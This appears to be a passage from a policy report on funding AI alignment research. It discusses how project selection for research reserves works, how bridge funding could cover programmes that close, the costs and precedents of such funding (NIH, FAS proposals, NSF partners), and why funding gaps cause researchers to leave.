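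These schemes show that governments can pay for unusual research, but none has shown that a reserve protects an immature line of alignment research. Who chooses the projects matters more than the size of the reserve. If the usual panel chooses, the money may go to slightly more adventurous versions of familiar projects.

Even sympathetic specialists have trouble finding work that is hard to explain. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* processed every alignment paper on a major preprint site and every post on the field's main forum. The reviewers tried to include early-stage ideas but admit that they mostly found work that was ready to write up as papers. A reserve would therefore need someone whose job is to look for researchers whose work is hard to explain and talk to them, as AISI's research sponsors talked to applicants. Resolution's grant includes a small budget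 for funding other groups, which could be a useful trial if it goes to researchers whose approach differs from Resolution's.

### A bridge when a programme stops

If a programme ends anyway, researchers need enough money to keep working while they look for another funder. Six months of support for the $50 million-a-year programme would cost $25 million. If the programme had a 10% chance of ending each year, the expected cost would be $2.5 million a year, or 5% of its budget. The funder would still need to have the full $25 million available at short notice.

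The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a foundation linked to the US standards agency could make up any shortfall in the enlarged centre's funding. It also wants Congress to authorise the centre for five years, with an independent review after three. Authorisation doesn't guarantee funding each year, so the Federation also calls for Congress to approve funding several years ahead, though nobody has tried any of these measures for the centre.

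Bridge funding has partial precedents. NIH can give one or two years of money to strong applications that narrowly miss ordinary funding, though this does not help if the government closes the programme. Foundations helped some scientists after the 2025 cancellations, but they had to design that help after the money had stopped.

Bridge funding for alignment research should be arranged in advance, because laboratory staff began leaving research when funding gaps lasted more than a month. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, which is very fast for $160 million but too slow for a group that can't pay next month's salaries. A private funder could agree the terms when the public programme opens and pay automatically if the programme closes. The funder would also need permission to read the proposals and contact the researchers. NSF's private partners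 had only some of these permissions.
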